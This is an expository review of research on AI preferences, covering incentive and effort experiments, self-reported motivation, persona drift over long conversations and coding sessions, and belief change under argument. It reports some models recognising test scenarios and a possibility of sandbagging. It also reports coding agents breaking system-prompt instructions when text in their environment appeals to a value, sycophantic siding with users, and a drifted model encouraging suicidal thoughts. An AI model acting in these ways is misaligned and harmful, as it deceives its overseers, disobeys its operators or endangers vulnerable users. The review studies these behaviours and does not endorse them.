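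Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a task done, or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings but have little other influence. If the first explanation is right, preferences should matter more when helpfulness does not determine what to do, as in donation advice, where a model can recommend its favourite and still be helpful. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also provide little evidence about what a model might do after deliberating, because the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

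### Preferred outcomes as rewards

Zhou and Ackerman tested the link between preference and effort more directly. They first fitted utilities that predicted the choices of seven models well. They then told each model that it was entering a writing competition, and that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

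The models wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and they translated passages from Chinese. Three other models compared the texts in pairs, in both orders, without seeing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers used the same procedure to test several other changes to the prompt.

| Prompt for the first text | Prompt for the second text | How often the judges preferred the first |
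|---|---|---|
| A plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An outcome the model ranks high | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from offering a preferred outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the average win rate was 48.7% to 53.6%, which allows for a slight benefit but nothing close to the effect of asking for more effort. These percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. Counting each tie as half a win for each side would bring the result closer to 50%.

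The finding holds for ordinary preferences as well as for strange ones such as those about nationality. Many of the high-ranked outcomes saved more lives than the low-ranked ones, but the models did no better work when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake. On Street's account, someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to reach Rome must see a reason to take the only plane there. The models consistently chose to save more lives in the questionnaire, but their writing showed no sign that they treated a better essay as a means of saving them.

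### Were the models already doing their best?

A reward can't improve work that is already as good as the model can make it, but these texts had room for improvement. When the researchers told models not to settle for a "merely adequate" text, quality rose in 25 of the 28 combinations. Some of this gain came from extra length. The instruction made the failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. After the researchers adjusted for length, the texts still showed other improvements, such as deeper arguments in the essays and more fluent translations.

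The comparison is limited because the plea is an instruction. It shows that the models could write better and would do so when told to, but not that any incentive would have motivated them. No promised good outcome in the experiment raised quality, so the experiment can't establish whether these models respond to rewards of this kind at all.

On standard tests, it is more plausible that the models were already doing their best. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the project by one of the researchers, reports that even the strongest plea they could write did not raise scores on difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming. Zhou and Ackerman also tried rewards on a programming test, where the models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% for none. If nothing in the prompt can raise the score, these results are weak evidence about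 whether preferences motivate models. A model at its limit could still sandbag, though, by deliberately doing worse.

### Did the models believe in the reward?

A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake, since an essay about bicycle lanes would not really decide the fate of 60 pandas. A model that had learned to recognize tests might then ignore the promise. The researcher replied that harmful causes changed the quality of the work even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. The researcher also pointed out that when models reasoned before writing, two other models read their reasoning and found signs of belief in the scenario much more often than signs of suspicion.

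The first reply is weaker than it looks because one of the harmful causes was research into bioweapons that would target particular ethnic groups. Developers train models to avoid helping with such research, so a mention of it might make a model write a shorter or more cautious text whether or not it believed that the sponsor existed. The harm result therefore shows that the models did not ignore the sponsor's offer, but it doesn't show that they believed the offer was real.

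The harmful causes affected essay quality even though the prompts ended by telling the model to "focus solely on the essay topic". This also answers the possible objection that the instruction may have led the model to ignore the reward.

Reasoning did not change the main result on essays, the only task on which the researchers tried it. Larger differences in utility did not produce a clear trend either. The preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, but this advantage came entirely from the political policies. The models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low, such as a national ban on abortion, but they wrote no better for their favourite policies than when no outcome was stated.

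So some evaluations affect the quality of a model's work, mostly by lowering it. The researchers chose the harmful causes themselves instead of taking them from each model's ranking, so the result doesn't show how low a model must rank a cause before its work gets worse. The 40.5% may also understate the aversion, since the analysis left out cases where models refused to write anything.

### Motivation that models report

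Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reached a more positive conclusion about the link between what models report and what they do. They asked five somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Explaining computer code scored high, and counting to a billion scored low. In separate conversations, the models had to choose one of two tasks and do it, and they tended to choose the one they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

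This is transfer from a stated preference to a revealed one, and it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models have consistent preferences among tasks they must carry out. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the finished work, at 0.33 to 0.41. But the tasks differed, so a model that rates a task low and then does it badly may only have predicted that it would do badly. Counting to a billion, for example, can't be finished in a chat. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what depends on it.

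When Nahum and colleagues did hold the task constant, they found a similar imbalance between gains and losses. Telling a model that its work was meaningless or futile reliably lowered its effort and the quality of the result. Praise, threats and promises of money raised the motivation that models reported, but their effects on the work varied from model to model. However, the discouraging prompts are partly instructions. One told the model that there was "no point in trying hard", and a model that obeyed it would do less regardless of its preferences.

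### Working out a model's goals from its diagnoses

The studies described so far measured a preference and then looked for its effects. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a model's decisions and calculates the preferences the model would need to have for those decisions to make sense.

The decisions are simplified medical diagnoses covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each patient, a model can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model for the probability p that the patient is ill. They need p because a decision depends on beliefs as well as goals. A doctor who sends a patient home might care little about missing an illness, or might be confident that the patient is well.

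Each kind of error has a cost. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed illness and c_D the cost of deferring. The expected costs of the three actions are then

$$L_{\text{ill}}=(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad L_{\text{well}}=p\,c_{FN},\qquad L_{\text{defer}}=c_D$$

Suppose that a missed illness carries a penalty of 4, a false alarm 1, and deferring 0.5. Ruling out the illness has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 12.5%, diagnosing it does when p is above 50%, and deferring does in between. A researcher who saw a model change its decisions at those two points could infer the ratios between the penalties, but not their absolute sizes, because doubling all three would leave every decision the same.

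Real decisions don't change so neatly, so Yamin and colleagues fit a random utility model, a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{-L_a}}{\sum_b e^{-L_b}}$$

The researchers choose the costs that make a model's observed decisions most probable, then count how often the model's actual decision has the lowest expected cost. For comparison, they ask each model to describe the costs it would use and score its decisions against that description.

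| Model | Decisions that fit its self-described costs | Decisions that fit the inferred costs | Fit after adding the model's own probability to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models did poorly at reporting their own goals. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 24.2%, below the one-third match rate expected from picking one of the three actions at random. All the models tended to overstate how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm. Asking about a particular patient instead of the general policy did not help much, and scores ranged from 28.0% to 60.4%.

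The method itself produces part of the difference between the first two columns, because the researchers fit the inferred costs to the same decisions they then use those costs to explain. A very simple policy can also produce a high score. In some of the settings, some models deferred in almost every case, which a deferral cost near zero would explain perfectly. Like the flat curves in the ladder test, such a policy is poor evidence of coherent goals.

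The last column shows an apparent improvement, but also an instability. The added probability was the model's own estimate from the same clinical facts, so it contained no new information about the patient. Yet the models deferred less when they saw it, and the researchers had to infer new costs to explain the decisions. A model might have taken the number for an outside opinion, which would give it some reason to be more decisive. Even so, the costs that describe a model's decisions under one prompt may not describe them under a slightly different one.

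The researchers showed this by predicting how much each model's decisions would improve if it received accurate probabilities and kept its original costs. The predicted improvements had a weak negative correlation with the actual ones (−0.26). When the researchers instead used the costs inferred from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

Models also only partly adopted goals that the researchers gave them. When a prompt specified the costs, the inferred ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many moved too little or too far, and some moved the wrong way.

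A simpler experiment supports the finding about self-description. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between options with four features, such as two drugs that differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. A formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the feature a model named as most important matched the one the formula identified only 61.0% of the time. Even that figure may overstate how accurately models describe their choices. The chosen option is usually better on only one or two of the four features, so a model that named one of those at random would match fairly often.

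### Questionnaires and games

People also fail to act on the values they report, so a gap between a model's reported values and its choices does not necessarily mean that it lacks values. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about values such as security, achievement and benevolence. The models and people then chose between actions in situations from Reddit posts, where each action represented a different value. The correlation between the questionnaire and the choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

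The "actions" here are still answers to multiple-choice questions, and they may reflect which action is better advice as much as what the models value. The ten models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, and they matched the human average just as closely. One explanation is that the actions written to represent some values, such as power, were worse suggestions.

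The questions may also have been too general. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how well behaviour is predicted by broad personality traits and by intentions about a specific behaviour, such as how cautiously the model means to play a card game. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy (here, giving in to social pressure) and implicit bias. The traits predicted almost nothing. Specific intentions predicted behaviour in the first three tasks with an average correlation of 0.40, close to the usual figure for people. On implicit bias the relationship was strongly negative, so a model gave more stereotyped answers in the conditions where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

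In those tests, the model could see its earlier answers while it acted. When the researchers put the questions and the behaviour in separate conversations, the relationship held for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for sycophancy. A model that has just written that it intends to resist pressure may go on to do so because that statement is in the conversation. A match between answers and behaviour within one conversation is therefore weak evidence of a lasting preference, and the separate conversations that Slama and colleagues used are a better test.

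Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compare 15 tests of economic preferences with behaviour in three games. They describe both with the same utility function:

$$U=\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E$$

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's earnings, and E is the effect on the environment. The weight θ_a is the share of the model's concern for earnings that goes to its partner, and θ_eq and θ_env measure its concern for equality and the environment.

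In one of the games, each player can keep tokens or contribute them to a common fund. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.8, so a player who weighs both players' earnings equally should contribute, and one who cares only about its own should not. The study's three models, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, weighed the two about equally in the preference tests, but θ_a was close to zero in all three games. The weight they gave the environment also fell, in several cases almost to zero.

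The researchers' method estimates short-sighted planning, random errors and a habit of repeating moves along with the preferences, so poor play is less likely to be mistaken for selfishness. A change in the situation might still justify some of the difference. The prompt gave the exact rule the model's partner would follow, which may have made the partner seem less like a person with interests. People also commonly accept more selfish behaviour in games than elsewhere.

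A description fitted to a model's play in one game helped to predict its play in the others, even though the rules were different. The models therefore had fairly consistent priorities across the games, but these differed from the priorities they showed in the preference tests.

### Choosing and trying

Transfer is most reliable when the second task calls for much the same judgment as the first. Donation advice repeats a judgment about impact, a choice between tasks follows the ratings of those tasks, and one game about sharing resembles another. In these cases the model only has to pick from the relevant options it is given. These conditions don't always ensure transfer, since models chose differently in the preference tests and the games even though both involved choices about money and the environment.

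Models' measured preferences mostly fail to carry over when they would have to motivate the model to do some other task well. The quality of an essay could affect pandas only through the sponsor's promise, and the models showed no sign of acting on that connection. The clearest exceptions involve harmful causes and refusals, where developers have trained models to withhold help from certain kinds of request. That training could produce these effects directly, without the model working out what its help would lead to.

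*Do LLMs Have Desires?* concludes that undesirable preferences found in paired choices are probably not a safety concern. This conclusion is too strong, because many uses of AI consist of making choices. A model that screens job applicants or decides which charity gets a grant could apply an objectionable ranking without trying any harder for the people it favours. The results on effort give some reassurance about a different risk, that models will secretly do worse work whenever they mildly dislike its purpose.

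## Persona drift over long conversations and tasks

Most of the studies so far put each question in a fresh conversation, but people use assistants for hours, and each reply depends on all the earlier text the model still receives. Persona drift is a gradual move away from the character a model presents at the start. Researchers have found it in many models, but they have mostly measured tone, role-playing and how models describe themselves. The few studies that repeatedly measure preferences find little change after long stretches of unrelated text and a good deal of change when someone argues with the model.

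### Instructions that wear off

Operators usually give a chatbot its character in the system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long models keep following this prompt. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a probe question and a small program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. Two copies of a model with different system prompts then talked for eight rounds. For each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with the probe question to see whether the copy under test still followed its prompt.

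Over 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's. A model told to reply in French might switch to English and then start to sound as cheerful as the character it was talking to.

The researchers suspected that the drift came from declining attention to the system prompt. Attention is the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others when it produces the next one. In a smaller model of the same family, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed about level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They call this explanation a hypothesis because they had only seen the drop in attention and the drift occur together. Artificially raising the attention on the prompt did reduce the drift, but it might do so even if the drift had another cause.

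Newer models also show persona drift. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned characters to seven models and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The characters faded, and the models' answers came to resemble those they gave with no assigned character. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a prompt made a model express strong or weak benevolence at the first of 100 turns, but its questionnaire answers then drifted back towards neutral. These models were returning to their defaults, so the results provide little evidence about whether the defaults themselves change.

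### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether the default assistant persona drifts. They studied activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text, in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model played 275 characters, from an evaluator to a ghost, and gave 1,200 answers as each one. For each character, the researchers averaged the activations from the answers that were in character. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the characters. A reply's position on the axis is how far its activations point in that direction.

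The axis causally affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, models more often took on a new identity. For example, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when prompted to act as an economist.

They then followed 100 conversations in each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with another model simulating the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

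A reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message rather than on the slow build-up that "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model that had drifted during an emotional exchange might therefore return most of the way if the user asked for a checklist. The conversation's history still matters indirectly, because each message depends on what came before it.

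The researchers also assigned models a character in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The farther the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. So the axis measures how unlike the assistant a model has become, but not what the model now favours.

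To hold models in place, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here h is the activation vector at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h,v⟩ is the position on it, and τ is a floor. If v has length one and the floor is 5, the formula moves a reply at 2 by 3 units in the assistant's direction and leaves a reply at 6 unchanged. The researchers set the floor near the assistant's usual position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

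Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose this setting from many based on its results on those same measures, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts. The prompts also deliberately assigned the model a harmful character. Evidence on unintended drift is limited to a few case studies. In one, Llama drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. None of this work tests whether a drifted model would rank outcomes differently.

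### Coding sessions of thousands of steps

Coding keeps a model close to its assistant persona in short conversations, but coding agents can work for hours. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from volunteers. Their main comparison uses one 9,643-step session in Anthropic's Claude Code. At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the history, added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language is, and discarded the copy after the reply. Another model scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is how much lower a model scores after the real history than after meaningless filler of the same length.

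Seventeen of 23 models from ten organizations had a gap of at least 0.3 points on the five main questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. Newer models vary just as much. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Session length mattered little. Across all 57 sessions, drift in Claude Sonnet 5 was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Compaction, in which the software replaces older history with a summary, changed the gap by an average of only 0.03 points. Shuffled histories and histories from unrelated sessions had similar effects to the real one. Having some real coding work in its context seems to be enough to make the model drift. This fits *Drift No More?* (2025), in which models' divergence from their original goals levelled off instead of growing with every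 turn.

Two features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. In the main comparison, every model read the same Claude transcript as if it were its own past, so some of the change may be imitation of Claude's style. The scores also depend on the judge. When Ding and colleagues used five judges on the larger collection, the judges disagreed about whether the average gap was positive, but they agreed on which models drifted more than others. Simple counts of hedging and expressive words in the main session also showed a similar shift.

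The main change was in whether models would voice a preference. Their answers to questions about their identity stayed nearly the same. A model that answers "I don't have preferences" in a new chat may say "Python" after a coding session. If a preference is a disposition to choose, a model can have preferences while denying that it does, and this one might pick Python in either setting if forced to choose. The benchmark scores how a model talks about having a favourite, not which favourite it has, so it provides very little evidence that preferences changed.

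### What a reminder restores

A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought almost every model in the main comparison back near the top of the scale. But part of the reminder told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which is the kind of answer the judge was scoring for. On other tests of whether models kept to a required format, a placebo exchange that didn't mention identity worked equally well. The recovery shows that these models could still follow a recent instruction after a long session, not necessarily that they had regained a lost character.

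Reminders work less well when the assigned character is far from the model's default. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, repeating the full description reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Specific instructions about which behaviours had faded reduced it by 87%. Ding and colleagues' reminder moves a model towards the character its developers trained, while Leins and colleagues' reminders have to keep it away from that character. Ding and colleagues also usually asked their question straight after the reminder, whereas Leins and colleagues scored whole stretches of conversation.

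### Where conversations between models end up

Conversations between models can settle into a recognisable state when no person steers them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Anthropic that this happened more than 90% of the time when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other. The copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and ended by exchanging symbols with hardly any words.

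Ko and Geiping looked for such states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies on different topics clustered together, apart from those of other models. The clusters also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend.

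When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards the other's cluster. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27%. Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, and the partners of several other models became more flattering.

This study also had each model rate its stance on a five-point scale after every turn. Models with no assigned side settled at different levels and did not become steadily more extreme. When assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutral, and GPT models that began as opponents sometimes ended up in favour. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive even as its replies came to resemble its partners', so a model's style can change without its stance changing. The softening is hard to interpret, because a model that gives up its assigned side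 may only be returning to its own view.

### An agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as if he were someone else. It also told its user that it couldn't send messages on Discord, the chat service they were using. The agent had been receiving automated "heartbeat" messages that prompted it to check for things to do, and the obvious explanation was that these had gradually weakened the persona.

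Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, found that this explanation was wrong. The agent never failed in 46 tests in which the system prompt described Paul, including a replay of the original conversation. The fault was in the software, which sent the description when a session began but left it out when the session resumed. Without the description, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and one heartbeat had as much effect as fifteen. Putting the description back restored the persona in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

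Agents without the description didn't always fail. They made no such mistakes in 20 tests when they had just spoken as Paul in a rich conversation with a person. Normal behaviour also didn't prove that an agent had returned to the Paul persona. Some agents resumed an ordinary conversation after the user corrected them, but when asked who was speaking, only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description.

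The agent suddenly lost its instructions, so this wasn't drift. The tests concern which name the model attaches to "I" and don't show whether the agent would have made different choices as Claude than as Paul. Still, an operator who wants to know what changed in a long-running agent should first check what text the model is receiving.

### Preferences after long technical text

Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences in long contexts by putting their forced-choice questions after material from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and fitting the utilities again. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the new utilities correlated highly with those from the short prompts. They also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes across ten checkpoints as the amount of text increased. In GPT-4o-mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these are changes per checkpoint, the steepest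 adds up to about 0.6 on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3, which could reverse a close preference but not a strong one.

The test was mild. The text was unrelated to the questions, it was a fixed document rather than a conversation, and nobody tried to change the model's preferences. Software is also a subject on which Lu and colleagues found little drift. The result is good evidence that length alone does not scramble these two models' rankings, but it doesn't show what happens in a long emotional conversation or a long argument.

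A model's answers to a questionnaire can also stay stable while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing assigned characters described themselves almost identically at turns 6 and 18. For characters with strong traits, the average self-rating changed by 0.20 points, while outside ratings of the same characters' behaviour fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt's wording.

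*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) inferred values from what simulated people said across repeated conversations. By the stricter of two criteria, 1.9% of the people played by GPT-4o changed their position, as did 6.4% of those played by the small model Gemma-4-E4B. The method probably misses some drift, because it compares the first two conversations with a complete record that includes them. Even so, the results show no sign that values steadily weakened.

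### Preferences under argument

Changes are much larger when the conversation is about the question itself. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to help with, then repeated the questions after ten rounds of debate or persuasion by another model. They also gave the models tasks in which each available action, such as choosing a vegan restaurant, implied a position.

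| Model | Answers changed after debate | Actions changed after debate | Answers changed after persuasion | Actions changed after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-5's answers changed far more than Claude's, but the two models' actions changed at about the same rate, so the answers alone made Claude look much steadier than it was. In both models, the answers shifted within the first few rounds, while the actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

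These are raw rates, so they include some chance reversals. The researchers also chose questions on which models tend to disagree, and answers to those are probably easier to shift. Reading had weaker effects. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

A good argument is a reason to change one's mind, so a high rate of change isn't necessarily a fault. One way to tell whether an assistant is simply siding with the user is to argue both sides. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants this way on 38 topics, in Brazilian Portuguese. A simulated user argued for a claim over five turns in one conversation and against it in another. The researchers counted it as sycophancy if the assistant ended up on the user's side both times. The median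 assistant did this on 50% of topics when the user kept asking for its opinion, and on 79% when the user only argued.

If an assistant is persuaded in both directions, something besides the merits of the case is influencing it. But the higher figure may overstate how much its views changed. In the arguing condition, the judge looked at whether the assistant conceded points or pushed back, and an assistant can concede many points out of politeness without changing its mind. Nobody asked the assistants afterwards to choose between the two positions with the debate set aside.

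Related views can also shift together. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh et al., 2026), Llama 3.1 8B played more than 3,000 people while another copy of the model tried to make their beliefs more extreme. A questionnaire every five turns showed that their attitudes hardened, mostly early in the 30-turn conversations. Related beliefs hardened too, while an unrelated one stayed fairly stable. This is some evidence that the attitudes were connected, but a small model playing a person may have just been writing a plausible story about someone becoming an extremist.

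Pressure can also bring out a value that a model already has. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested agents whose system prompts conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents broke their instructions more often when text in their environment appealed to a safety-related value. The number of steps had a less consistent effect. An agent that breaks an instruction to protect security has drifted from its prompt, perhaps because its preference for security is more stable than its preference for following the instruction. That explanation doesn't fit every model, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

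### Tedious work and notes to a successor

The work a model does can shift its stated attitudes, even when no one argues for a view. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised a technical document in 3,680 sessions. In half of them, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The models then filled in a political survey, and they expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy after the repetitive work. The shift was small, about 2–5% of the scale, although for Sonnet it was more than half a standard deviation. Unequal pay and a rude manager made no large difference.

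The researchers accept that the models may have been playing a frustrated worker, a role common in their training text. Some models also showed signs of knowing they were in a study. A later test of 320 sessions is harder to explain as a temporary effect of one conversation. Models wrote a short note for a future copy of themselves, and new copies read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. The copies that received notes from the repetitive job also expressed less faith in the system, although the notes rarely mentioned politics. Starting a new conversation removes the effects of the old one only if none of the old text is carried over.

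## Assigned roles and representations inside the network

A model's persona can drift unintentionally, but a user can also change it deliberately with a single line of text. This makes it unclear whether the surveys measure the preferences of the network as a whole or only those of the character it is playing, which in most surveys is the default assistant. The Assistant Axis can't resolve this because it doesn't measure what a character prefers.

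### Simulated politicians

Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate politicians by putting a line such as "You are Joe Biden" before their usual forced choices, and fitted separate utilities for each politician. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who is also on the American left, and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump.

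By the formula given earlier for reworded questions, the first two would disagree on about 6% of randomly chosen pairs of outcomes, and Sanders and Trump on about 46%. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 50%. A one-line instruction can therefore replace most of a ranking that hardly changes when researchers translate the questions or relabel the options. This holds even if the simulations misrepresent the real politicians.

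The result has at least two explanations. The network may have no preferences beyond those of the characters it can produce, or the assistant may keep its own preferences while it plays Trump on request, as an actor would. The two can't be distinguished from the answers alone, because an actor who stays in character gives the character's answers.

### Roles that say little about values

In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They generated 200 fictional people with random ages, religions, occupations, countries and other demographic details. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, then answered two standard questionnaires about values as each person. On average, about 60% of the answers were the same option out of six.

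The researchers measured this concentration with an inertia index:

$$I = 1-\frac{H}{\log_2 6}$$

H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they spread. The index is 0 if all six options are equally common and 1 if every answer is the same.

| Moral concern | Inertia index | Answers on the two commonest options |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 90.6% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 88.5% |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.20 | 68.1% |
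| Authority | 0.19 | 66.0% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 61.9% |

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from the roles they assigned. Being told to play a divorced 33-year-old farm manager in Italy gives a model little information about how to answer questions on cruelty to animals, whereas a model playing Trump can draw on his long public record. Answers did change when a demographic detail was relevant to the question. In the three models where the researchers could check, support for tradition averaged 2.48 for non-religious characters and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. A character's sex made almost no difference to any value.

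People of most backgrounds agree that hurting a defenceless animal is very wrong, so an accurate simulation of 200 varied people would also produce concentrated answers on harm. Without human answers for comparison, we can't conclude from this concentration that the model's own values are overriding the role.

Lee and colleagues also found that the average answers from three separate sets of 200 characters correlated at about 0.99. They take this as evidence that the values lie in the models. This evidence is weak, because the average answer of 200 random people would also barely change with a new sample, even if the individuals disagreed strongly.

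*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) separates variation within a role from variation between roles. Fifteen models answered 30 moral questions ten times as each of 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. When a model repeated a question in the same role, the average standard deviation of its ratings was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. The standard deviation between roles was much larger and more uniform across the models, from about 0.66 to 1.04 points. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a model can give nearly the same answer every time in one role and still change with the role about as much as other models do.

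### Reading preferences from activations

Researchers have looked inside networks for evidence that answers can't provide. Their main tool is the linear probe, a simple formula that they train to read a quantity from a network's activations:

$$\hat{u} = w\cdot x + b$$

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, 5,376 numbers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The formula multiplies each activation by its weight in w, sums the results and adds a constant b. With only two activations, 2 and 1, weights of 3 and −1, and b at zero, the reading û would be 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Researchers choose the weights that best reproduce known values on training examples, then test the formula on new examples. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the reading.

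Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on the activations for single outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, to predict each outcome's utility. The probes predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers conclude that the network represents utility internally. Some of the improvement may occur simply because larger models make more orderly choices, which are easier to predict.

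*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026), a research post about Gemma 3 27B, examines more closely what such a probe detects. The model saw two tasks at a time, chose one and did it. The 10,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researcher fitted a utility to each task from about 15 comparisons, and repeating this three times gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals. Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

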